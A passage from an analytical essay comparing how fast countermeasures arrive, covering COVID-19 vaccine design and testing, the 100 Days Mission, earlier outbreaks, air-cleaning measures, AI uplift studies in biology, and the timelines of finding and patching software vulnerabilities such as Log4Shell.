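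Because of the old RSV disaster, the scientists also knew to check whether partial protection made the disease worse. Corbett and colleagues deliberately gave some mice too little vaccine, infected them, and found no sign of this. Without the RSV research, a developer might have skipped this test, or a regulator might have worried about the problem without knowing how to look for it.

A team starting from nothing in January 2020 would plausibly have been delayed by some months. It would have had better tools than McLellan had in 2008, and the fact that his group solved the structure of the new spike by 3 February suggests that parts of the work had become fast. But his group had used 2P to make the protein it imaged, and a newcomer would first have had to get a decent image of a spike that wouldn't keep its shape.

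### Money, parallel trials, infections and quick reviews

Other explanations for the speed mostly concern the 277 days after the first injection. Wellcome's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) puts the usual time from the start of human trials to a licence at 8.8 years, so something besides the design must have changed.

The US government's award of up to $483 million to Moderna can't explain how the company reached its first trial so quickly, because it came on 16 April 2020, a month after the trial's first injection. Smaller sums from funders such as CEPI did help developers early on. Government funding can explain the speed of later development, because companies could combine trial phases and make doses before they had results if governments covered the losses.

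The severity of the epidemic also saved time, because trial participants were infected sooner. Science News compares Pfizer's trial with trials of a vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus. Pfizer had its first efficacy results after 105 days, when almost 2.4% of the placebo group had been infected. The HPV trials took 529 days, and the article counts the difference, 424 days, as time saved. But by then 3.8% of the HPV placebo group had been infected. At a steady rate, they would have reached 2.4% after about 334 days, so a fairer estimate of the time saved is about 230 days, which is still large. A vaccine against a pathogen that spreads slowly, or that control measures have nearly stopped, could spend far longer in phase 3, however good its design is.

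Review accounts for another 283 days in the article's total of 1,437, because the FDA took 21 days over Pfizer's application instead of the usual ten months. Regulators had told companies in advance what evidence they would need, and they read data as it arrived. (The total doesn't measure the value of the earlier research at all, because the article starts counting when the first doses were ready for people.)

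Wellcome tried to compare the explanations directly by reviewing 683 publications, consulting 88 experts and listing 32 factors. The publications, the interviews and a survey all indicated that earlier research on vaccine platforms and on SARS and MERS had shortened the timeline, as had combined trial phases and quicker reviews. The interviews were mixed on the size of the investment. The ratings measure agreement between sources, not how many days each factor saved. The experts included people from vaccine companies and research funders, and the study left out manufacturing. It does show that people close to the work thought the earlier research mattered, and that few of them thought it was enough.

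I'd expect the factors to depend on each other.

Governments were more willing to pay for doses in advance because early results looked good, and quick trials were worth paying for only because there were already candidate vaccines to test.

### Vaccines that lacked part of the research

If the earlier research made Moderna fast, developers without some of it should have been slower or less successful. The evidence that this research sped up development is weaker than Moderna's example suggests.

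AstraZeneca's vaccine used a harmless virus to deliver the spike, without the 2P change. According to Wellcome, it received European authorisation in January 2021, one month after Pfizer's. Sinopharm's vaccine, which China approved at the end of December 2020, contained whole killed virus. That method is more than a century old and doesn't require choosing a protein. So neither 2P nor mRNA was necessary to produce a vaccine within about a year. However, AstraZeneca's partners at Oxford had also done research in advance, through their earlier work on MERS.

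Novavax's vaccine used the 2P design but delivered the spike as a finished protein, and Europe did not authorise it until December 2021. The design hadn't delayed the vaccine much, since the first human trial began in May 2020. The company then had trouble manufacturing the vaccine to a consistent standard at scale. Knowing the right antigen saved Novavax little time once production became the slow stage.

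CureVac's vaccine is the closest thing to a test of a single ingredient. Like Pfizer's and Moderna's, it used mRNA, lipid nanoparticles and the 2P spike, but CureVac did not modify the mRNA's building blocks. In June 2021 the company reported an efficacy of 48%, against about 95% for Pfizer's vaccine and 94% for Moderna's. The missing modification may not explain the whole gap, because CureVac also used a lower dose (12 micrograms per injection, against 30 for Pfizer and 100 for Moderna) and ran its trial later, when newer variants were causing nearly all the infections. The low dose may itself have resulted from the missing modification, since unmodified mRNA provokes more inflammation and people tolerate less of it, but the variants were unrelated. The comparison suggests that the modification improved the odds of success, which means a higher p in the formula (d + t)/p, but it is weak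 evidence that the modification made development faster.

Merck stopped developing its two vaccine candidates in January 2021, after early trials showed that they produced weaker immune responses than infection did. One candidate used the same carrier virus as Merck's successful Ebola vaccine. A platform that has worked against one virus can evidently fail against another, although Merck had also started later than its rivals.

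Advance research at the University of Queensland didn't lead to a usable COVID-19 vaccine. Its scientists had developed a "molecular clamp" to hold viral proteins in the shape they have before fusing with a cell, and CEPI had been funding it since 2019 as a way to respond quickly to new diseases. The vaccine produced a good immune response, but the clamp contained a fragment of an HIV protein, and volunteers who didn't have HIV began to test positive for it. The university and its partner, CSL, stopped development in December 2020, partly because replacing the clamp would have taken another year and other vaccines were already succeeding.

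These cases are few, and each differs from Moderna's in several ways. They fit the idea that the research raised the chance of a very effective vaccine better than the idea that it made the first vaccine available sooner. Even the effect on quality is uncertain for 2P, since Kramer notes that further tests would be needed to judge how much it contributed to the vaccines' efficacy.

Decades of research can achieve little against a difficult target, as with HIV. The virus's outer protein belongs to the same class as the RSV and coronavirus proteins, and McLellan had come to Graham's institute to work on HIV. The group he joined tried several structure-based designs, but none produced the immune response it wanted. McLellan told Kramer that you couldn't tell whether the virus was too good or the ideas were bad.

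HIV differs from the COVID-19 virus in ways that matter more than the amount of research. It mutates rapidly and hides in the body's own cells, and almost nobody clears it naturally. Most people recover from COVID-19, which showed from the start that an immune system could beat that virus. The HIV example therefore shows that more years of research don't always lead to a faster response, but it doesn't refute the value of advance research. Tom Denny of the Duke Human Vaccine Institute told Science News that HIV research had helped to build the delivery systems that COVID-19 developers used. He said "we got lucky" that these systems worked so well against the new virus.

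The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic is at the other extreme. Wellcome puts the time from the first detected case to an authorised vaccine at 153 days. Manufacturers already changed the strain in their flu vaccine every year, laboratories had the tests, and regulators had agreed on the procedure. Much of the time saved came from not having to prove everything again, as manufacturers would for a vaccine against a wholly new virus.

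### Whether the rollout could have begun in August

If testing took most of the time, a different way of testing might have saved more time than any further research on vaccine design. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the US rollout could have begun four months earlier, in August 2020, and that this would have prevented between 130,000 and 350,000 American deaths over the next two years.

His plan depends on human challenge trials. Researchers would vaccinate half of a few hundred volunteers and then expose every volunteer to the virus, instead of waiting for infections. He thinks this could be finished within two months, including recruitment and both injections. For vaccinations to start in mid-August, the trial would have had to begin by mid-June, about two weeks after Moderna's phase 2 started.

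The two ends of his range come from two methods. For the lower figure, he moved the actual vaccination curve four months earlier and reduced deaths among the extra vaccinated people, using official data in which the unvaccinated were about 16.6 times as likely to die. This method leaves out the infections that vaccinated people would not have passed on. For the higher figure, he used an epidemic model that includes those infections and assumes that people relax their precautions when deaths fall. Neither method allows for uncertainty about the date, and when he varies it by two months either way, the range widens to between 63,000 and 500,000.

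A small trial provides little evidence about safety. If none of 250 vaccinated volunteers has a particular reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 80. With 15,000 vaccinated people, about as many as in Moderna's phase 3, the limit falls to 1 in 5,000. Challenge trials usually recruit young, healthy people, while most of those who died of COVID-19 were old. Tabarrok replies that the risk to volunteers was tiny compared with more than two thousand deaths a day. This is a strong argument for running such a trial but a weaker one for vaccinating millions of people on its results alone, though a large safety trial could have continued during the vaccinations.

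Supply is the more serious problem for Tabarrok's estimate. In the last few weeks before authorisation, an earlier decision would have meant earlier injections, because officials had 6.4 million Pfizer doses ready to release within a day of authorisation. By his model, approval in mid-November would have saved 17,000 to 112,000 lives. The case for August is weaker, because in May 2020 Watson expected Moderna's manufacturing partner to produce its first US batches in July, and Pfizer didn't choose its final candidate until late July. Tabarrok argues that companies would have expanded sooner if they had expected a quicker decision, and he shows that vials and needles were plentiful. That might have produced some doses by August, but it is much harder to believe that the whole vaccination curve could have moved forward by four months, as both of his estimates assume.

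Even so, a smaller rollout to nursing homes in September or October could have saved many lives. Design took only two days, so speeding it up could not have helped nearly as much.

### An antibody treatment from the same year

Scientists developed a second countermeasure, the antibody bamlanivimab, alongside the vaccine, but its development time was divided differently. Bamlanivimab, first called mAb555, attaches to the virus's spike and stops the virus from entering cells. The company AbCellera found it in the blood of a recovered patient, and the drugmaker Eli Lilly produced it.

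| Step | Bamlanivimab | Days after the sequence | Moderna's vaccine, days after the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or design begins | 27 February | 48 | 0 |
| First human trial | 1 June | 143 | 66 |
| Phase 3 begins | 3 August | 206 | 199 |
| US emergency authorisation | 9 November | 304 | 343 |

Graham says that the antibody took five months to reach phase 3 and the vaccine took 6.5 months. But the antibody's time is counted from the start of the search for it on 27 February, and the vaccine's from the release of the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January. The vaccine reached phase 3 a week before the antibody did.

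Moderna could design its vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence, but the antibody's developers had to wait for somebody to catch the disease and recover. The antibody entered its first trial 77 days after the vaccine, then caught up in testing. Lilly began a phase 2 trial on 17 June and announced a positive result 91 days later, on 16 September. The volunteers were already ill, so the researchers didn't have to wait for people to become infected. The FDA then authorised the antibody on the phase 2 results, without waiting for phase 3, and did so 39 days before it authorised the vaccine.

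Bamlanivimab was useful only briefly, because it binds to a single site on the spike protein and variants with changes at that site soon spread. In April 2021, about five months after authorising the antibody, the FDA withdrew permission to use it on its own.

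## Doing tests and building factories before an outbreak

Vaccine developers have sometimes had the science before an outbreak began, and people still waited months for protection. These cases are almost a test of how much delay remains when developers need very little time to understand a pathogen and design a vaccine.

### Swine flu, Ebola and Sudan virus

Manufacturers had this kind of head start in the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic because they already made seasonal flu vaccines every year. American laboratories identified the first case on 15 April, and the FDA approved vaccines on 15 September. The first people received a dose on 5 October, 173 days after the first case. Infections in the United States peaked later that month, before most people could get a dose. Officials had expected 120 million doses by mid-October. In August they lowered the forecast to 45 million, and by 23 October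 they had about 16 million.

Production was the slowest stage. Most manufacturers grew the vaccine virus in hens' eggs, and the World Health Organization (WHO) said in July that the new strain was yielding only a quarter to half as much as usual. More factories would have helped, but so would a strain that grew better or a method that didn't need eggs, and finding those takes research. Research can therefore sometimes speed up production too.

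Before the 2014 Ebola epidemic, a vaccine existed but hadn't been tested in people. In 2005 Canadian government scientists and their colleagues reported that one injection of rVSV-ZEBOV, a livestock virus that carries an Ebola protein, protected monkeys. Nobody ran a human trial for the next nine years because companies didn't expect to earn back the cost. Ebola outbreaks had been small and had struck poor countries. Guinea's outbreak became public in March 2014, the first volunteers received the vaccine that October, and an efficacy trial began in Guinea in spring 2015. By then the epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people, was already shrinking.

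In the Guinea trial, researchers vaccinated each patient's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts, either immediately or 21 days later. After the first ten days, nobody in the immediate group fell ill, compared with 16 people in the delayed group. The researchers published these results in July 2015, about four months after they started. If someone had paid for the early human trials before 2014, the efficacy trial could have begun months sooner. It would also have been better to learn about side effects before the outbreak. Researchers in Geneva paused their trial in December 2014 because some volunteers developed joint pain, and they resumed with a lower dose.

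Vaccination began a week after officials declared an Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. Even so, the outbreak lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people. Armed groups attacked health workers and many residents distrusted them, so the delays came during the rollout instead of before it.

Sudan virus is related to the virus that rVSV-ZEBOV targets but needs its own vaccine. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus on 20 September 2022. Candidate vaccines existed, but the first doses for a trial arrived 79 days later, after the last patient had gone home. When Uganda declared another outbreak on 30 January 2025, it already had doses in the country and a trial protocol ready, and vaccination began four days later.

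The 2025 trial tested the logistics better than it tested the vaccine. The entire outbreak had 14 confirmed or probable cases, fewer than the delayed group alone had in Guinea. Researchers could collect data on safety and antibodies, but there were too few cases to measure efficacy. Researchers also can't tell whether the vaccine helped to end the outbreak, because health workers were tracing and isolating contacts at the same time, and the 2022 outbreak had ended without a vaccine.

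| Outbreak | What existed beforehand | Time taken | Slowest stage | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, 2009 | A routine for making flu vaccines | 173 days from first detected case to first doses | Production | The strain grew poorly in eggs |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | A vaccine that protected monkeys | About a year from public report to efficacy trial | Testing | Nobody had paid for human trials |
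| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | Candidate vaccines | 79 days from declaration to arrival of doses | Production and delivery | Doses weren't ready in the country |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Doses and a trial protocol | 4 days from declaration to first vaccination | Testing | Too few cases to measure efficacy |

Scientists can test a vaccine's safety before an outbreak, but if health workers stop the outbreak quickly, an efficacy trial may never show whether the vaccine works.

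### How the 100 Days Mission would save time

The 100 Days Mission deals with this problem by authorising a vaccine before anyone has measured its efficacy. Its supporters also think developers could save some time without authorising vaccines that early. Saville, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days*, argued that adopting the best practices already in use would shorten development. Proto (2022) reports their estimate as 250 days.

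CEPI's longer report of the same title gives 250 to 300 days, which CEPI describes as an improvement of about 15 to 25% on the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. But 300 days would be only 8% shorter than Pfizer's 326. The estimate assumes that developers have already made vaccines against a related virus and have no trouble making enough doses for the trials. It is a judgement about what is feasible, based on public information and interviews with 46 people, and nobody has tested it in practice.

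| Step | COVID-19 vaccines | With best practice | In the 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, animal tests and first trial doses | 9 to 14 weeks | 5 to 7 weeks | About 30 days |
| Early human trials | 13 to 19 weeks | 13 to 15 weeks | About 60 days |
| Phase 3 trial | 16 weeks | 15 weeks | Continues after authorisation |
| Filing and review | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | About 10 days |

With best practice, the steps add up to 36 to 40 weeks, or 252 to 280 days. CEPI thinks developers could save another two to four weeks by starting phase 3 sooner. Little waste is left to remove, because COVID-19 developers had already cut the waiting between activities from about 12 months to less than three weeks.

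Getting from 250 days to 100 saves another 150 days, 105 of them by no longer waiting for the phase 3 trial. So most of the extra speed depends on regulators accepting weaker evidence at first. They would authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk once it had produced a good immune response, then extend its use as evidence of efficacy arrived. Saville told Proto that the situation would have to involve "a highly lethal, highly contagious virus", because the benefits would have to outweigh the added risk. Advance research could still help by giving regulators better reasons to take that risk.

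### What has to exist beforehand

A vaccine library would hold prototype vaccines for many virus families. Graham counted 26 virus families known to infect humans. He proposed taking vaccines against 30 prototype viruses from these families through phase 1 trials, and vaccines against about 90 more through animal testing. CEPI thinks a team with a suitable prototype could design a new vaccine in two days. Developers could also start human trials while animal safety studies were still running, because they would already have results from similar vaccines.

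A vaccine library may not help against a new virus, because the virus may differ from its relatives in ways that affect whether a vaccine works. CEPI notes that even variants of the COVID-19 virus differed in how well they escaped immunity. The business case is also weak, as it was for Ebola, because many of the vaccines would be for diseases that never cause a pandemic.

Regulators could review a platform's safety data before an outbreak, and then treat a new vaccine built on that platform much like a new strain in the seasonal flu vaccine. CEPI thinks agreed approval procedures and better data sharing could save about a month. They would help less with a safety problem caused by the new antigen, such as the worsened disease in the 1966 RSV vaccine trial.

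Trial protocols, trained staff and laboratories have to be in place before the outbreak too. Pfizer's long-standing agreement with the trial company ICON helped it recruit volunteers quickly at 153 sites. A trial network needs regular work between pandemics, or its staff will leave. Even a well-run network can't speed up the immune response, which takes 14 to 21 days to develop fully. If a vaccine needs two injections 28 days apart, the injections and the response take 42 to 49 of the 60 days, leaving 11 to 18 days for recruitment, laboratory work and checking the results. The plan therefore works best with a single-dose vaccine, or with an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts protection.

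The biggest scientific gap in the plan is probably its reliance on immune signs, such as antibody levels, to judge whether a vaccine works. Antibody levels that protect people from one virus may not protect them from a related one, and during a new outbreak nobody has had time to find out which levels are enough. CEPI cites a chikungunya vaccine as a precedent, because the FDA had agreed to judge it by immune response. The FDA approved that vaccine in 2023 but suspended its US licence in August 2025, after reports of serious side effects. The suspension was about safety, so it doesn't prove that the antibody measure was wrong, but it does show that trials with a few thousand people can miss safety problems.

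In 2020, China and Russia authorised vaccines before phase 3 results. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on 22 July, a little over six months after the virus's sequence came out, and Russia authorised Sputnik V in August. CEPI says these early approvals caused no evident harm. Their timing also suggests that skipping the wait for phase 3 isn't enough to reach 100 days without the other preparations.

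Reserved factories are the last major requirement. CEPI wants "warm" facilities, which keep running between pandemics and can switch products within days or weeks. It estimates that starting several manufacturing steps in parallel would save about two months, and that quick transfers to warm facilities would save one or two weeks more. The first trial doses could take five weeks for an mRNA vaccine and up to seven weeks for others, longer than the 30 days in the plan. CEPI also expects production to limit how many people get the vaccine after day 100, so most people could still be waiting even if the vaccine is ready on time.

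All of this assumes that somebody reports the outbreak early. Countries have a reason to delay, because others may close their borders to them. The 100 days don't include any delay before day 0.

### How many deaths earlier vaccines would have prevented

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated what such a vaccine would have achieved in the last pandemic. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. Then they moved the start of vaccination in the model to 20 April 2020, 232 days before it actually began, and counted deaths up to the end of 2021.

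If each country had kept its historical vaccination pace and restrictions, the earlier start would have prevented 8.33 million more deaths, or 57% of the excess deaths in that period. That averages about 36,000 fewer deaths for each day gained. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the prevented deaths and high-income countries for 1.33 million. Many poorer countries had vaccinated few people before the Delta variant arrived in 2021, while rich countries had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent.

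Barnsley and colleagues then added more production, so that supplies never ran short, and better health systems and distribution, so that every country vaccinated at least 40% of its people in the first year. Together these raise the number of deaths prevented to 11.01 million, 32% more than with speed alone. But governments would probably have lifted restrictions sooner had vaccines arrived earlier. In a scenario where they do so quickly, speed alone prevents 5.76 million deaths, and adding production and health systems raises this by 60%, to 9.20 million. Production and delivery therefore prevent more deaths when governments lift restrictions sooner. Countries would also have spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions with speed alone, and 133 fewer with all the investments.

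The scenario called "speed alone" also assumes a lot of advance preparation, so the 8.33 million is not all due to faster research. The model moves the real vaccination campaign, including its doses, forward by 232 days. But manufacturers used much of 2020 to expand production while the trials were running. To repeat that campaign from April, they would have needed most of the factories and materials before the outbreak.

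The study also has no scenario with better production and health systems but the original start date, so it cannot show which investment would have saved more lives by itself. In *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, Libotte, dos Anjos and colleagues (2022) estimate that starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating faster could together have prevented about 31,657 deaths in the Brazilian state of Rio de Janeiro. This estimate does not show which change alone would have saved more lives either.

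Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vaccination might have changed how people behaved and which variants evolved. The totals are less certain than their narrow ranges suggest, because those ranges don't cover these unknowns. The conclusion that an earlier start would have saved millions of lives is much more reliable. CEPI paid for the study, although the researchers say they were free to design it as they wished.

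### Funding and AI design in 2025 and 2026

According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas", and the arrangements for activating a response quickly remain under-tested. The *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) says that most candidates, counting treatments and diagnostic tests as well as vaccines, have stalled at phase 1. Phase 1 might be far enough for a vaccine library, since Graham's plan took its prototypes no further. But when a disease is already causing outbreaks, stopping there leaves people without a usable product, as happened with Ebola in 2014.

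Governments have been cutting the budgets that pay for this work. The Secretariat reports that the United States closed the NIH centres for discovering antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, a programme for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The US health department cancelled its support for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine in May 2025. In August it announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, saying it preferred other vaccine technologies. CEPI later offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of the flu vaccine. The cuts remove some of the trials and manufacturing experience that would make mRNA quick to use, though researchers keep what they already know about it.

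AI has meanwhile become better at designing proteins. The Secretariat expects AI to speed up development, and points to CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine and to VaxSeer, an MIT system that helps choose flu vaccine strains. If a good prototype exists, though, design takes only two of the 100 days, so even instant design would leave 98 days of work. AI could help much more with virus families that nobody has studied closely. Software that predicts a protein's shape and suggests how to hold it still might replace some of the years that McLellan and Graham spent on RSV and MERS. Such software might also raise the chance that a candidate works, which would save whole rounds of testing.

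CEPI cautions that although the computing is fairly mature, scientists don't understand the immune system well enough for software to predict a vaccine's efficacy. Developers would still need to make the doses, recruit volunteers and wait for their immune systems to respond. SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built around a computer-designed protein particle, received its first approval in South Korea in June 2022, almost two and a half years after the virus's sequence came out.

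### Protection that works against unknown pathogens

People can protect themselves from many airborne pathogens without identifying them. A good respirator filters out at least 95% of the particles that are hardest to catch. Manufacturers already know how to make respirators and regulators know how to certify them, so understanding, design and testing take no time during an outbreak. The limit is usually production or the size of the stockpile. In March 2020 the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Reusable respirators reduce the number needed, but people still have to know about the danger, wear them and fit them tightly.

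Air filters can work before anybody has detected an outbreak. In a well-mixed room, the average concentration of infectious particles is

C = E/(λV),

where E is the rate at which infected people release them, V is the room's volume and λ is the rate at which ventilation, filters and other processes remove or inactivate them. If ventilation changes the air twice an hour and filters add the equivalent of four more changes, λ triples and the concentration falls by two thirds. The filters do less for someone standing right next to an infected person. Rollout is the slowest stage, because owners have to install filters in millions of buildings, pay for the electricity and replace the filters when they clog. If they wait for an outbreak before starting, they lose most of the advantage.

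Far-UVC lamps inactivate microbes with ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, which barely penetrates the living layers of the skin and eyes. Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, found that the lamps reduced airborne bacteria in the chamber by about 98%, equivalent to adding 184 air changes an hour to its existing three. The result is impressive, but it comes from bacteria sprayed into a test chamber. Testing is the slowest stage for far-UVC because researchers still need better evidence on how many infections it prevents in ordinary buildings, on its long-term safety, and on the ozone the lamps produce. If that evidence is good, production will become the slowest stage, because few companies make the lamps.

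These measures could slow the spread of airborne diseases while developers work on a vaccine, and the rate of spread largely determines how much harm each day of delay causes. They would do little against diseases that spread through food, insects or body fluids.

### If someone uses AI to plan a biological attack

These measures matter more in a deliberate attack, because the attacker could choose a pathogen that no library covers and release it in several cities at once. The Secretariat warns that AI design tools could make it easier to create new or modified pathogens. The danger depends partly on whether AI can help people without laboratory training.

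*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best direct evidence, from a randomised trial. The researchers gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from slightly unhelpful to very helpful.

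Novices gained far more from AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Together, the two results suggest that practical laboratory skill was still a barrier for beginners using the models of 2025. That barrier is a weak reason to delay defensive work, because the models keep improving while factories, trial networks and building ventilation take years to prepare.

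## Finding, fixing and updating vulnerable software

Patching software can take longer than the 326 days it took to make the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine, even though patches need no factories. Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, a US health research agency, said in August 2025 that healthcare organisations needed 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

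A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets somebody do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files. If a friendly researcher finds it before attackers do, the software's maintainers can release a patch, and owners can install it, before any harm occurs. Otherwise, attackers can exploit the vulnerability and cause harm before defenders know there is anything to fix.

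### Finding flaws and writing patches

Flaws can survive for years in code that many people have checked. Anthropic describes one that automated tools had hit five million times without detecting it. AI is now making the search for flaws much faster. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, on one of the most heavily reviewed C libraries. The company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the model built a full testing setup in under a day, and estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks. OpenAI funds the project, so the estimate isn't independent.

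The time needed to write a patch varies a lot. After Trail of Bits privately reported eight issues in aiohttp, a networking library, its maintainers fixed all of them within hours. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by its model took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only include patched flaws, which were then 75 of the 530 Anthropic had reported, so the true average is probably longer.

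DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well computers could find and fix software flaws by themselves in its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for them and wrote patches. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% and patched 25%.

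The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Each task cost about $152, but tasks also included proving that a flaw existed and assessing bug reports, so this is not the cost of fixing a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and AI models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. One team working alone would have paid less per flaw, since several teams often fixed the same one.

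The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, according to CyberScoop. The sample is tiny, but the failure to patch the C flaws matters because much of the world's basic software is written in C.

The 45 minutes end when the system submits its patch, so they don't include getting a maintainer to accept it or a hospital to install it. At an organisation that takes 491 days, cutting patch-writing from two weeks to 45 minutes would save about 3% of that time, even if the full two weeks counted towards the 491 days.

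### Testing and release

Owners have good reason to test an update before installing it everywhere. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update to its attack-detection data. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. Most published installation times include some testing, because the figures rarely separate the two.

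Researchers also delay publishing the details of a flaw so that people can update before attackers learn how it works. By convention they wait 90 days after finding the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. But attackers can still learn from a released patch that a flaw existed. Writing patches faster can therefore put people who are slow to install them in more danger for a while, because attackers learn of the flaw earlier but these people don't update any sooner.

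### Installation and the attackers' head start

The best recent figures on how quickly organisations install patches come from the phone company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. It looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists as used by attackers. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, down from 38%.

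Qualys, which sells patching tools, supplied some of Verizon's data and counted individual instances, where an instance is roughly one flaw on one machine. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, and that about 9% stay open indefinitely. He also reports a median of 9 days from detection to repair. This is compatible with Verizon's 43 days if 9 days is the time for one machine and 43 days is the time for a whole organisation, which has to find and fix every copy.

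If a response ends once patches protect most of the machines at risk, this one ends within four weeks of the listing. This standard is lenient for software, because an attacker may need only one unpatched machine to get into an organisation.

The number of vulnerabilities to fix has grown much faster than the capacity to fix them. In Qualys's data, vulnerability instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. The median repair time held steady, but the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its figures do suggest that organisations are working as quickly as before on far more flaws.

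Attackers have meanwhile become much faster. Google measures the average time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. This was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, so on average attackers began exploiting a flaw a week before its patch was released.

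| Step | Measured time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a search for flaws | Under 1 day, instead of 2 to 3 weeks | Trail of Bits, for one library |
| Writing a patch | 45 minutes on average | DARPA, for AI systems in the final |
| Writing a patch | 2 weeks on average | Anthropic, for serious flaws found by its model |
| Patching a flaw fully | 43 days (median) | CyberScoop, quoting Verizon |
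| First exploitation | 7 days before the patch, on average | Kutscher |

Together, the last two rows suggest that attackers are about seven weeks ahead. This estimate is rough because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and they start from different events. Google's average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could lower it a lot.

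When attackers use a flaw before a patch exists, installing the patch faster can only limit the number of victims. Defenders have to find the flaw earlier to prevent the first attack. So finding flaws faster is still valuable for the most dangerous ones, even when installing patches is the longest stage.

It isn't clear how much of the attackers' speed comes from AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. Kutscher of Mandiant, which investigates breaches, doesn't think 2025 was the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and says most successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. Both were describing 2025, before the strongest models of 2026 existed.

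### Log4Shell

Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software, has been public for almost five years, long enough to see how slowly the last vulnerable copies disappear. Log4j is a free tool for recording what a program does, and developers had built it into a huge number of Java programs. The faulty feature dated from 2013. On 24 November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba reported the flaw to the volunteers who maintain Log4j, and they released a patch 16 days later, on 10 December. News of the flaw had leaked the day before, and the internet company Cloudflare later found traces of attacks from 1 December.

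The first patch was incomplete. Researchers then found more problems, and the maintainers released three further versions by 28 December. When a patch fails after release, every owner has to install another one, whereas a vaccine developer whose candidate fails in a trial has to run another trial.

Many organisations didn't know they had Log4j, because it came inside other software. Google counted more than 35,000 affected Java packages, most of which included it only through another package. The developers of those packages often had to wait for another developer's update before releasing their own, and extra staff at the end of the chain could do little to speed up that part of the rollout. An accurate list of what each program contained would have helped organisations find Log4j, and they could have made one beforehand without any research.

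The security company Tenable found the Log4j flaw on about 10% of the machines and other systems it checked in December 2021 and on 2.5% in October 2022, when 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable system. Some repaired systems became vulnerable again, for instance when somebody installed an old program. In 2025 about 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype, the company that runs the main download site. Download figures are a poor measure of how many machines are vulnerable, but they show that developers were still building the flaw into software four years later.

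A faster patch could have saved at most 16 days. It would have mattered because the first attacks happened during those days, but it would not have helped the owners who took years to install any patch.

### Early access for defenders in 2026

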